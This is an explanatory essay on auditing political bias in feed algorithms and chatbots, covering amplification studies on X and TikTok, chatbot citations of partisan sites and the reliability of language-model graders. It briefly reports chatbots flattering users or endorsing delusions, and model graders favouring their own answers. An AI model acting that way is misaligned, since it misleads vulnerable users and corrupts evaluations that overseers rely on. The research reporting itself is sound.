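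The choice between ratios and percentage points matters here too. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, an increase of 3.9 points, or 72%. Among Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, an increase of 1.8 points, or 3%. Measured by ratios, the algorithm appears to have amplified conservative posts more than 20 times as much for Democrats as for Republicans and independents. Measured in points, it appears to have amplified them about twice as much.

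The experiment also measured opinions, and here the result depended on which feed people had used before. Of the participants, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the algorithm had these effects compared with staying put:

- The share who called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%.
- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
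- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change. The margins of error are wide (the increase for the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points), but an index combining all the policy and current-events questions also moved to the right.

The other 3,759 participants had been using the algorithm, and turning it off had no detectable effect on their political views. A lack of data is unlikely to explain this, because this group was three times as large as the other. Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone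 who then turns the algorithm off still sees posts from the accounts it led them to.

An auditor who uses the chronological feed as the baseline therefore risks underestimating amplification. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the participants' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If the algorithm leads a user to follow ten activists and then shows their posts about as often as the chronological feed does, the auditor would measure almost no amplification, even though the user saw those posts only because of the algorithm. For the same reason, a study that only turns an algorithm off can't show that the algorithm never had an effect. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election used that design and found no political effects.

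The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who had chosen the chronological feed and those who had kept the default. The first group was older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control. About 85% of participants said they had mostly stayed on their assigned feed. The opinion effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, so they do not show that X's algorithm makes Democrats more conservative.

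### Why TikTok audits disagree

Several studies of the 2024 US election found that TikTok steered users towards right-leaning videos. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) instead found a tilt towards left-leaning videos.

The researchers ran 68 test accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account began by searching for videos on an assigned topic and watching those that matched an assigned opinion. It then spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's recommendations for as long as 15 days. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1, to select which videos each account would watch, based on every video's title, description and transcript. Most accounts also watched any cooking videos TikTok offered, which gave the researchers a neutral topic for comparison.

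On TikTok, accounts interested in US politics saw 5,117 political videos. Accounts interested in the flat-earth theory saw 735 videos about it, those interested in vaccines saw 126, and those interested in climate change saw only six. Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds of accounts interested in the last three topics. This could mean that TikTok limits subjects that attract misinformation, but it could also be because cooking is extremely popular.

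Accounts that watched only one political side mostly received videos from that side, and TikTok treated left and right about equally. Four other accounts watched both sides and received mostly left-leaning recommendations, which started at about −0.7 and drifted to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (only left-leaning videos) to +1 (only right-leaning videos).

This is weak evidence that TikTok favours the left. The study used only four accounts, and it didn't measure amplification in the strict sense because it had no baseline for the supply of political videos. If people were posting far more videos critical of the government that month, even a random selection would have leaned left. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that events in the United States may explain the result.

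TikTok itself may also have changed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat several earlier audits. The platform changed so often that the researchers had to keep rewriting the software even during their own short study. Earlier teams had released little of their code and described their methods only briefly. When the researchers managed to rerun the audits, the overall findings differed significantly from the original ones.

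When two TikTok audits disagree, the cause may be a change in the algorithm, in what people post, or in the method. An auditor could partly separate these causes by running the old and new procedures side by side for a few days. If both gave the same result, changes on the platform would explain the difference from the earlier audit. The paper on reproducibility recommends repeating audits over long periods and on several platforms, which would also show how long a finding remains valid.

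### Counting position as well as presence

So far every post has counted equally, but many people never scroll past the first few. Yan and Wu found a case in which this matters. They compared the comments that left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts saw under 65 TikTok videos about the 2024 election. To measure the overlap, they used the Jaccard distance:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (comments on both lists ÷ comments on either list)

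If two accounts each see 50 comments and share 48 of them, there are 52 different comments in all, and the distance is 1 − 48/52, or about 0.08. The average in the study was below that, so the accounts saw nearly the same comments. But the order of the comments differed, and for about a quarter of the videos it differed considerably. Yan and Wu also compared accounts with the same politics, because even those don't see identical lists. For some videos, the lists differed more between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts than within each group.

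To take order into account, an auditor can give each position a weight that falls towards the bottom of the list:

rank-weighted exposure of a view = sum of the weights of posts with that view ÷ sum of all weights

A simple way to weight each post is 1 ÷ rank, so the first post counts 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.33. A weight of 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1) falls more slowly down the ranking.

In *RADio* (2022), Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues use such weights to measure the diversity of news recommendations. They compare two distributions, P and Q. For example, P could be the share of each political view among all the articles available that day, and Q its rank-weighted share in the recommendations. Their general formula is:

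D(P, Q) = Σ Q(v) × f(P(v) ÷ Q(v))

The sum runs over all views v, and the choice of the function f determines the particular measure. One well-known choice gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(v) × log₂(P(v) ÷ Q(v))

This becomes infinite if the recommendations leave out a view completely, which is a case that an auditor would particularly want to score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

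JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The measure runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Suppose that half of the available posts are left-leaning and half are right-leaning, and that a feed shows three of each. If each post is weighted by 1 ÷ its rank, the six weights add up to 2.45. If the left-leaning posts come first, their share of the exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.33) ÷ 2.45, or about 75%.

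| Order of posts | Left share, unweighted | Left share, rank-weighted | JS divergence from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| L L L R R R | 50% | 75% | 0.048 |
| L R L R L R | 50% | 63% | 0.012 |
| R R R L L L | 50% | 25% | 0.048 |

All three feeds would look balanced in an unweighted count. The rank-weighted scores separate them, but the divergence is the same for the first and third feeds, so it measures the size of an imbalance and not its direction. It also isn't zero for the alternating feed, because one side has to come first, so an auditor should average over many feeds before drawing conclusions. The scores also depend on the weights. With the gentler ones, the left's share in the first feed falls from 75% to 64%. Ideally, the weights would be based on how far users scroll, which the platform knows and outsiders mostly have to guess.

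*RADio* applies the same formula to five questions, each with its own comparison.

| Measure | Property of the recommended articles | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topic and complexity | What the user has read before |
| Fragmentation | News stories covered | What other users are shown |
| Activation | Emotional intensity | The available articles |
| Representation | Political viewpoints | The available articles |
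| Alternative voices | Presence of people from minority groups | The available articles |

The comparisons can give conflicting results. If an auditor applied calibration to politics, a feed of only left-wing articles would get a perfect score for someone who reads nothing else, but would score badly on representation. *RADio* leaves the choice of which result is better to the news organisation, whose goals may range from serving readers' interests to exposing them to minority views.

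### Sources cited by chatbots

A chatbot that searches the web also affects which sources get exposure, because it selects which ones to name and link to. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked 168 answers from seven chatbots for citations of 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. Six of the sites were left-leaning and six were right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

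ChatGPT cited such sites in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. If the 168 answers were divided equally, each chatbot gave 24, so these figures correspond to 17 answers for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. That gap is probably real, but the one between Copilot (13) and Gemini (10) could easily be due to chance. The prompts involved the 12 sites, so the rates aren't estimates for election questions in general.

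Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often. If they had published three times as many articles as the right-leaning networks, the chatbots would have cited both sides at about the same rate per article. If they had published ten times as many, the chatbots would have cited right-leaning articles at a higher rate. The gap therefore shows which side users encountered more often, but not whether the chatbots were more likely to cite a given article from that side.

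NewsGuard benefits if people worry about chatbots' sources, because it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Anyone can check its counts by looking at whether an answer contains a link. This commercial interest is more of a reason to be careful about the prompts and sites, since NewsGuard chose them itself.

Ordinary search results are a natural baseline for AI citations. NPR and NewsGuard used them in a test of foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, so there was little amplification by that baseline. This doesn't show that the sources were harmless, because a chatbot and a search engine can have the same fault.

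The share of answers with at least one partisan link also differs from the share of all links that are partisan. An analysis of the midterms by the group Innovating for the Public Good covered 151,872 AI answers with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer (Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). If one of ten links leads to a partisan site, NewsGuard's method counts the whole answer, although the site received only a tenth of the citations. But that site may have supplied the answer's main claim. In 7.7% of the answers NewsGuard examined, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, which seems more serious than a link at the bottom.

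The Washington Post tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence their answers about the election. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the Post's finding that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers and Copilot in 75%. Citation patterns can change within weeks. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. Companies' choices also affect which sites their products promote. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up material from a group of these websites, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

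### When is unequal amplification unfair?

A platform found to amplify one side more than the other can reply that it applies the same rules to everyone and that the two sides behave differently. Efstratiou and colleagues examined this defence for Twitter. They found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility under the algorithm whether the viewer was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. But right-leaning accounts also posted more agitating content (30% of their posts on average, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts), and Musk had replied to or reposted them about twice as often as expected by chance. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. They conclude that the right probably gained because of its behaviour and its links to Musk rather than its politics.

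The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't fully rule out political bias in the algorithm. Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments. Adjusting for Musk's attention is also questionable. If a newspaper editor gave more space to columnists he liked, and he mostly liked conservatives, a statistician who adjusted for the editor's taste would find no political bias, even though readers would still get a conservative newspaper.

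Agitating content is a harder case, because a platform could argue that a rule rewarding it treats both sides alike, since anyone may post it. The researchers who collected the Twitter data found that the algorithm showed more emotional and hostile posts, and that these were not necessarily what users said they wanted. This finding weakens any defense that the platform is serving users' preferences.

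A neutral rule can also have unequal effects when the sides start with different shares of the feed. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithm cut posts from liberal and conservative news outlets by similar proportions, 56% and 59%. Because the feed had contained more liberal news, liberal outlets lost 4.8 percentage points of the feed and conservative outlets lost 1.8.

Finally, whether amplification is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. Conservative posts made up 31% of the political posts in those users' chronological feeds and 34% in the algorithmic ones. This increase is a bias towards conservatives if a platform should preserve the mix that users chose, but a small improvement if it should give both sides equal space.

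A better formula can't settle these questions, so an auditor could report the raw amplification first, then the figure after each adjustment, such as for posting style or the owner's attention. Readers could then use the adjusted figure if they think rewarding agitation is legitimate, or the raw one if they consider it part of the problem.

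## Can the graders and the scores be trusted?

Anthropic's paired-prompt test of six chatbots produced 16,200 answers, and one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded them all, including its own. Each score therefore depends on the grader as well as the chatbot, and a poor grader can overstate or understate a chatbot's bias.

### From rubric to score

According to the test's documentation, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader reads a pair of answers and a rubric with criteria such as evidence and persuasiveness for an argument, or originality for a story. It has three options: the first answer is better (A), the second is better (B), or the two are similarly helpful (C). The grader is a language model, which gives every possible next word a probability, and Anthropic records the probability of "C". If this is above 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed, so a pair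 at 0.51 counts as much as a pair at 0.99.

The choice of cut-off can affect how many answers count as acknowledging opposing views. Claude grades each answer from 1 to 5 on how far it does so, and Anthropic adds up the probabilities of a 4 and a 5. For the published percentages, it compares that total with a cut-off of 0.5. Anthropic also used GPT-5 as a second grader, which doesn't provide its probabilities and had to give a rating directly. To match GPT-5's ratings as closely as possible, Anthropic had to lower Claude's cut-off to 0.1. An answer with a 30% chance of a 4 or 5 would count at that cut-off but not at 0.5.

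Scores also depend on how strict the rubric is. Anthropic points out that models would rarely pass if both answers had to contain a word like "although" in the same position, while a rubric that compared only length would miss loaded wording. An auditor therefore can't compare a 95% from one test with a 95% from another that uses a different rubric.

### How graders go wrong

A grader may prefer an answer because of its position in the pair. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders from nine companies on three established benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. They presented each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of half, and Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 points. Qwen was one of the worst graders but also the most repeatable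 in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts again, so an auditor who checked only repeatability would have chosen it.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested graders on 419 pairs designed to mislead them. Reversing the order within each pair changed between 11.7% and 32% of the verdicts, depending on the grader. The more accurate graders changed their verdicts less often.

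In a political test, this error can look like bias if one side always comes first. In the rubric that Amayuelas and colleagues used, the supportive request is dialogue A and the opposing one is dialogue B. Their grader marked the supportive side as getting extra help 11.5 times as often as the opposing side, and a preference for the first dialogue may have contributed. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because answers for the opposing side contained more hedging when the grader rated each answer separately, and a search for refusals found 2.86 times as many on that side.

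The evidence on whether an answer's length biases graders is mixed. For all 21 graders Norman and colleagues tested, the difference in length between two answers had almost no correlation with the verdict. But Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 in the smallest grader and about 0.13 in the better ones. The padding test seems more relevant to an audit because it changes the length without changing the argument.

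Graders may also favour their own answers. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every grader ranked its own answers higher than outside graders ranked the same answers. This comparison is better than counting how often a grader picks its own answer, since that answer may be the best. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, ranked them higher than the other graders did.

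Not every model shows this effect. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, Cohere's Command-A called its own pairs even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than two other graders did, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference for themselves. Choosing a different model from the same company may not avoid the problem, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites findings that graders favour their own model family and also other models that behave like them.

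Finally, graders may have political leanings. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) summarises older studies in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones. A grader with a leaning may still be useful. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared models' ratings of 250 news segments with people's. The ratings from Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini explained 82% to 84% of the variation in the human ratings, although earlier research had found different political biases in the three models. But a grader could follow people this closely and still place every segment slightly too far to one side, so the result is stronger evidence that models can rank texts than that they can locate the centre.

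### How much does agreement prove?

Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's grading by having other models grade part of the test. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with it on 94% of pairs and GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on only 85%, so Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people. But these percentages don't measure how often the models agreed with people, and they are high partly because most pairs pass.

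Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if two graders agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. For example, suppose two graders each pass 95 of 100 pairs and agree on 92.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 91 | 4 |
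| First grader fails | 4 | 1 |

If the graders passed pairs at random, each at their actual rate, they would both pass a pair 90.25% of the time and both fail it 0.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Each grader judged five pairs unfair, but they agreed on only one of those pairs.

The actual kappas were higher than in the illustration. Anthropic reports 0.76 between its two Claude graders and 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Much of the difference is probably due to Llama 4, which scored only 66% and brings the average pass rate of the six chatbots down to about 90%. At that rate, 92% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.57. For chatbots that pass 95% of the time, the graders may agree much less about which pairs are unfair.

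Norman and colleagues found that graders' percentage agreement with human verdicts on a popular benchmark was 34 to 41 points higher than their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A grader with "85% agreement" had a kappa of about 0.48. If the benchmark's three labels were equally common, as they describe, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap is probably there because their percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie. Their warning that a grader's rank on one benchmark may not carry over to another is better supported. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

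Claude's and GPT-5's grades differed most on Llama 4, and Anthropic examined those pairs by hand. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed. It also passed pairs in which both answers were useful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs. Both graders used the same rubric but weighted substance differently.

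Amayuelas and colleagues ran into almost the same problem a year later. On 2,419 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed, with a kappa of only 0.28. The researchers read 12 of the disputed pairs and agreed with Gemini's rating on 11. Typically, the answer for one side had changed the subject or rebutted the arguments it was supposed to make, and GPT-5.4-mini had accepted it because it was long. Twelve pairs are a small sample, but two teams have now found OpenAI models lenient in the same way. The worst topics and the side that got less help were the same under both graders, but the overall percentage differed, so an auditor shouldn't apply a pass mark of, say, 90% without naming the grader.

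### Why graders that agree can share a bias

*PoliticsBench* (2026) deliberately used graders with different politics. Grok 4.1 was the furthest right of the models in its early tests, GPT-4.1-mini was the furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the middle. Agreement between the graders, measured by kappa, was between 0.84 and 0.91. The researchers then gave them three control texts, on a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning. The left-leaning text averaged 50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3, but the balanced one got 15.5, with hardly any difference between graders. Perhaps all three graders put the centre in the wrong place, or perhaps the "balanced" text leaned left and the graders were right. The graders would agree with each other in either case, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is correct.

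An auditor needs human ratings to tell the difference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings by three people and five models for each of 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

| What they rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
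| Whether the answer made things up | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether it met checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two questions, the models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but much less with people. The models apparently shared a standard that people didn't. This gap was much smaller where the rubric had a verifiable answer. The answers concerned health, money and everyday life, not politics, but even-handedness is surely more like the first two questions than the third.

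Adding graders doesn't solve this. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between graders, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger panels moved closer to the models' shared standard. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with majority votes. A small Qwen model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one sample to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because it kept making the same mistakes. Panels of models from different companies also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

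Several graders can also agree and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws its author's earlier finding that AI agents spread errors when they read each other's messages. That finding was based on a rise in the share of false statements, which went from 0.289 to 0.554 in a later version of the experiment. But the grader had counted any mention of a false value, including sentences in which an agent pointed out another agent's mistake. Three graders from three companies reproduced most of the increase when they counted mentions, but found an effect indistinguishable from zero when they counted only what the agents themselves asserted. People have not yet checked these labels. A grader of political answers could make the same error by marking down a chatbot that quotes an inflammatory claim to rebut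 it.

### Correcting for a grader's errors

If people label a sample of answers, the auditor can estimate the grader's sensitivity (the share of biased answers it catches) and specificity (the share of fair ones it clears). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) then recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

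*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula from the fact that flagged answers are either biased answers the grader caught or fair ones it flagged by mistake.

Suppose a grader flags 8% of answers as biased, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.8 − 0.05), or 4%. Out of 1,000 answers, 40 are biased, and the grader flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 fair answers, for a total of 80. The uncorrected rate is twice the true rate, and most of the flags are false alarms.

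The correction's reliability depends on the labels used to calculate it. If the auditor estimated the specificity from 100 fair answers, five of which the grader wrongly flagged, the real specificity could plausibly be from 0.89 to 0.98. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to almost 8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the grader does little better than guessing.

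The same paper notes that an auditor can reuse one set of labels for several chatbots only if the grader errs at the same rate on all of them. The dispute over Llama 4 suggests that the error rates will often differ. A grader that accepts evasive answers will miss more unfairness in a chatbot that evades questions than in one that argues badly.

A very low flag rate is especially suspect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader of customer-service agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one test it flagged nothing, but that result set no upper limit on the number of defects. As a rough illustration, the paper gives a true rate of 29% to 56% as what a reported rate of 10% might mean with such a grader.

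This matters for OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. If that is the share its grader flagged, false alarms must be extremely rare, and the main uncertainty is how many biased answers the grader missed. If it flagged only one in five, the true rate could be as high as 0.05%. OpenAI says it checked the grader against reference answers, but doesn't report what share of biased answers the grader flagged. OpenAI also wrote the reference answers itself, and the grader, GPT-5 thinking, was one of the models being tested.

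### How wide is the margin of error?

Even a perfect grader leaves uncertainty, because the test covers only some of the requests that people could make. The usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of independent pairs)

Anthropic made its 1,350 pairs by combining 150 topics with nine tasks, so the pairs may not be independent. A chatbot that treats abortion unevenly in an essay may well do so in a story too, in which case the second pair adds little information. For an illustrative score of 95%, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points if all 1,350 pairs are independent, but about 3.5 points if only the 150 topics are.

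The truth is probably in between, and statisticians estimate it from the correlation between pairs on the same topic:

effective number = pairs ÷ (1 + (pairs per topic − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,350 pairs are worth about 397 independent ones, and the margin is 2.1 points. (The same formula explains why panels of graders disappoint. Five votes whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent votes.)

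On this basis, the gaps between the top four chatbots in Anthropic's test, which scored 94% to 97%, could easily be luck, but Llama's 66% is too low for luck to explain. GPT-5's 89% is less clear, and an auditor should compare it with the others topic by topic, since all six chatbots answered the same prompts.

An auditor can include the grader's errors in the margin of error by using the method in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). The study used a model to judge 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, after checking it on 164 labelled pairs. It then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of whole papers and new plausible values for the model's sensitivity and specificity. An auditor of chatbots would draw whole topics instead of papers. The margin still wouldn't cover an error shared by the people who supplied the labels.

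### When human raters disagree

People don't judge political answers from a neutral position either. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. When the researchers told participants that the chatbot was biased against them, more people in both parties said it was, and the gap between the parties was no longer statistically significant. What people heard about the chatbot changed their opinion of it, so raters shouldn't know which company's answer they are reading.

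Westwood, Grimmer and Hall hid the models' names in their survey of perceived slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The 10,007 participants compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics, giving 180,126 assessments. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions.

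Hiding names doesn't guarantee sincere ratings. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) warns that some partisans give answers they don't believe in order to send a message, and they can usually tell which side a text helps.

When the parties disagree, the result can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 20% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans call an answer slanted. The overall figure would be 40% on a panel with equal numbers of each, 32% on one that was 70% Democratic, and 48% on one that was 70% Republican. Equal numbers give both parties the same influence, while a representative sample gives more to the larger party. People who support neither party have no influence unless the auditor recruits them.

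Averaging makes sense when raters differ because they were tired or misread something, since such errors tend to cancel out, but much less sense when they differ by party. The 40% in the example describes neither group, and it would be the same if 40% of each had objected. An auditor should report the groups separately and could treat a slant as established only if most raters in both see it. But this rule lets either party block a finding, and it would miss a slant that only the people it targets recognise, such as a subtly insulting term.

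Human disagreement also complicates the check on the grader. Mukherjee and colleagues show that comparing a model with the average of three people makes the model look better than it is, because the average is less erratic than any one person. On the question with checkable requirements, averaging raised the model's correlation with people from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. For a fair comparison, the auditor can set one person aside and compare both that person and the model with the remaining two.

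### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Graders from several companies | Another full round of grading for each | They may share a bias |
| Grading each pair in both orders | Twice as many gradings | Other biases remain |
| Hidden identities | Very little | The text may reveal its author or its side |
| A human-labelled sample | Many hours of paid reading | The people may disagree or share a bias |
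| A published rubric | Developers can train models to satisfy it | Graders may interpret it differently |

Abboud and colleagues combined several of these in their test of how models judge international conflicts. Their main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, came from a company whose models they weren't testing. A second grader from another company rescored every pair and ranked the models consistently with the first. Both graders also rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, which made little difference. Two people assessed 50 pairs without seeing the graders' scores. The design is sensible, but 50 pairs is a small sample. If a grader matched the people on 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points.

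Adding graders is affordable, but the number of judgements grows quickly. Anthropic's test has 8,100 pairs across its six chatbots, so three graders reading each pair in both orders would have to make 48,600 judgements. Hiding identities takes almost no effort, but it may achieve little with model graders. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, it removed only about 8% of their preference for their own answers, presumably because they favour their own style even when it is unlabelled.

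Human labelling takes a lot of time, mainly because biased answers are rare. If 4% of answers are biased, people would have to read about 1,750 random answers to find 70 biased ones, and 70 is still a modest number for estimating the grader's sensitivity. If two people each spend three minutes on every answer, the reading takes 175 hours in total. The auditor can save time by labelling a larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones, then adjusting the estimates for the uneven sampling, but must include enough unflagged answers to find out what the grader misses.

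Publishing the rubric lets others find its faults. Anthropic released its rubric, which allowed Amayuelas and colleagues to discover that graders interpret it differently. OpenAI, by contrast, published a simplified version of its grader's instructions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the political neutrality of the two encyclopaedias, defines neutrality by eight conditions. Because these resemble Wikipedia's policy, the researchers also tested whether the definition unfairly favoured Wikipedia. An auditor could publish the rubric but keep some prompts secret to make it harder for developers to train for the test.

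The human-labelled sample seems the best use of a small budget, even if the auditor can afford only one grader. It is the only remedy in the table that can directly reveal a mistake all the graders make. The people who label it should come from more than one political side, or the auditor may replace the graders' shared bias with the labellers'.

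## Does a test result describe what users receive?

Many auditors collect answers through an API, but most people use an app or a website, where the company may add a system prompt, web search, filters and memories of earlier conversations. The company can also change any of these, or the model itself, without telling anyone. So even if an auditor grades every answer correctly, the score may be wrong for the system that people use.

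### The API and the website

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to the APIs and websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March to May 2026. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks covering subjects such as school maths, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They turned off memory, opened a new chat for each question and submitted each prompt to the API and the website within seconds. All seven systems scored higher through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average.

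That difference matters because the top four chatbots in Anthropic's paired-prompt test were only three points apart. The order of the systems also changed on the social-bias benchmark, where GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

The largest gap was on the benchmark most like a paired-prompt test. The model reads someone's account of a personal conflict, then a version with right and wrong reversed, and fails if it takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse on the website than through the API. An auditor who tested only the API would have badly underestimated how readily the website's version agrees with users.

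Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the website by adding system prompts that people had circulated online. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average difference in accuracy, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones might work better. Still, adding a system prompt, as Anthropic did for three of the six chatbots in its test, probably doesn't make an API test equivalent to testing the product.

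An auditor can't correct for this by subtracting 3.4 points either, because the gap varies in direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a user with delusions or conspiracy theories in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants rated ChatGPT's replies. GPT-4o flattered the user, endorsed delusions or otherwise behaved badly almost twice as much through the API as in the chat window. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. Both models are now old, but there is no obvious reason the gap would be more predictable for new ones.

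Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested how cautious the two versions are. In October 2025 they sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to ChatGPT and Gemini, a fifth of them about political ideologies. One of their graders judged that both websites had moderated 18% of their answers, compared with 13% for ChatGPT's API and 9% for Gemini's. The five-point gap for ChatGPT could easily be luck, and the graders agreed poorly about what counts as moderation. (Kappa between the model graders and people was never above 0.24.)

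ChatGPT's website and API differ more clearly in the news sources they cite, and this difference has political consequences. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a 2025 study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, compares the two using more than 24,000 answers to questions about the news in German-speaking countries. According to The Decoder, welt.de and bild.de, two conservative outlets owned by the publisher Axel Springer, supplied about 13% of the website's citations but only 2% of the API's. Welt.de was the website's top source but ranked 61st through the API.

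Axel Springer has a licensing deal with OpenAI, but that may not be why the website favoured its outlets. The website also favoured well-known outlets in general, and public broadcasters made up 34.6% of its sources, compared with 12.2% through the API. Whatever the reason, an auditor who measured exposure through the API would hardly have noticed the two outlets.

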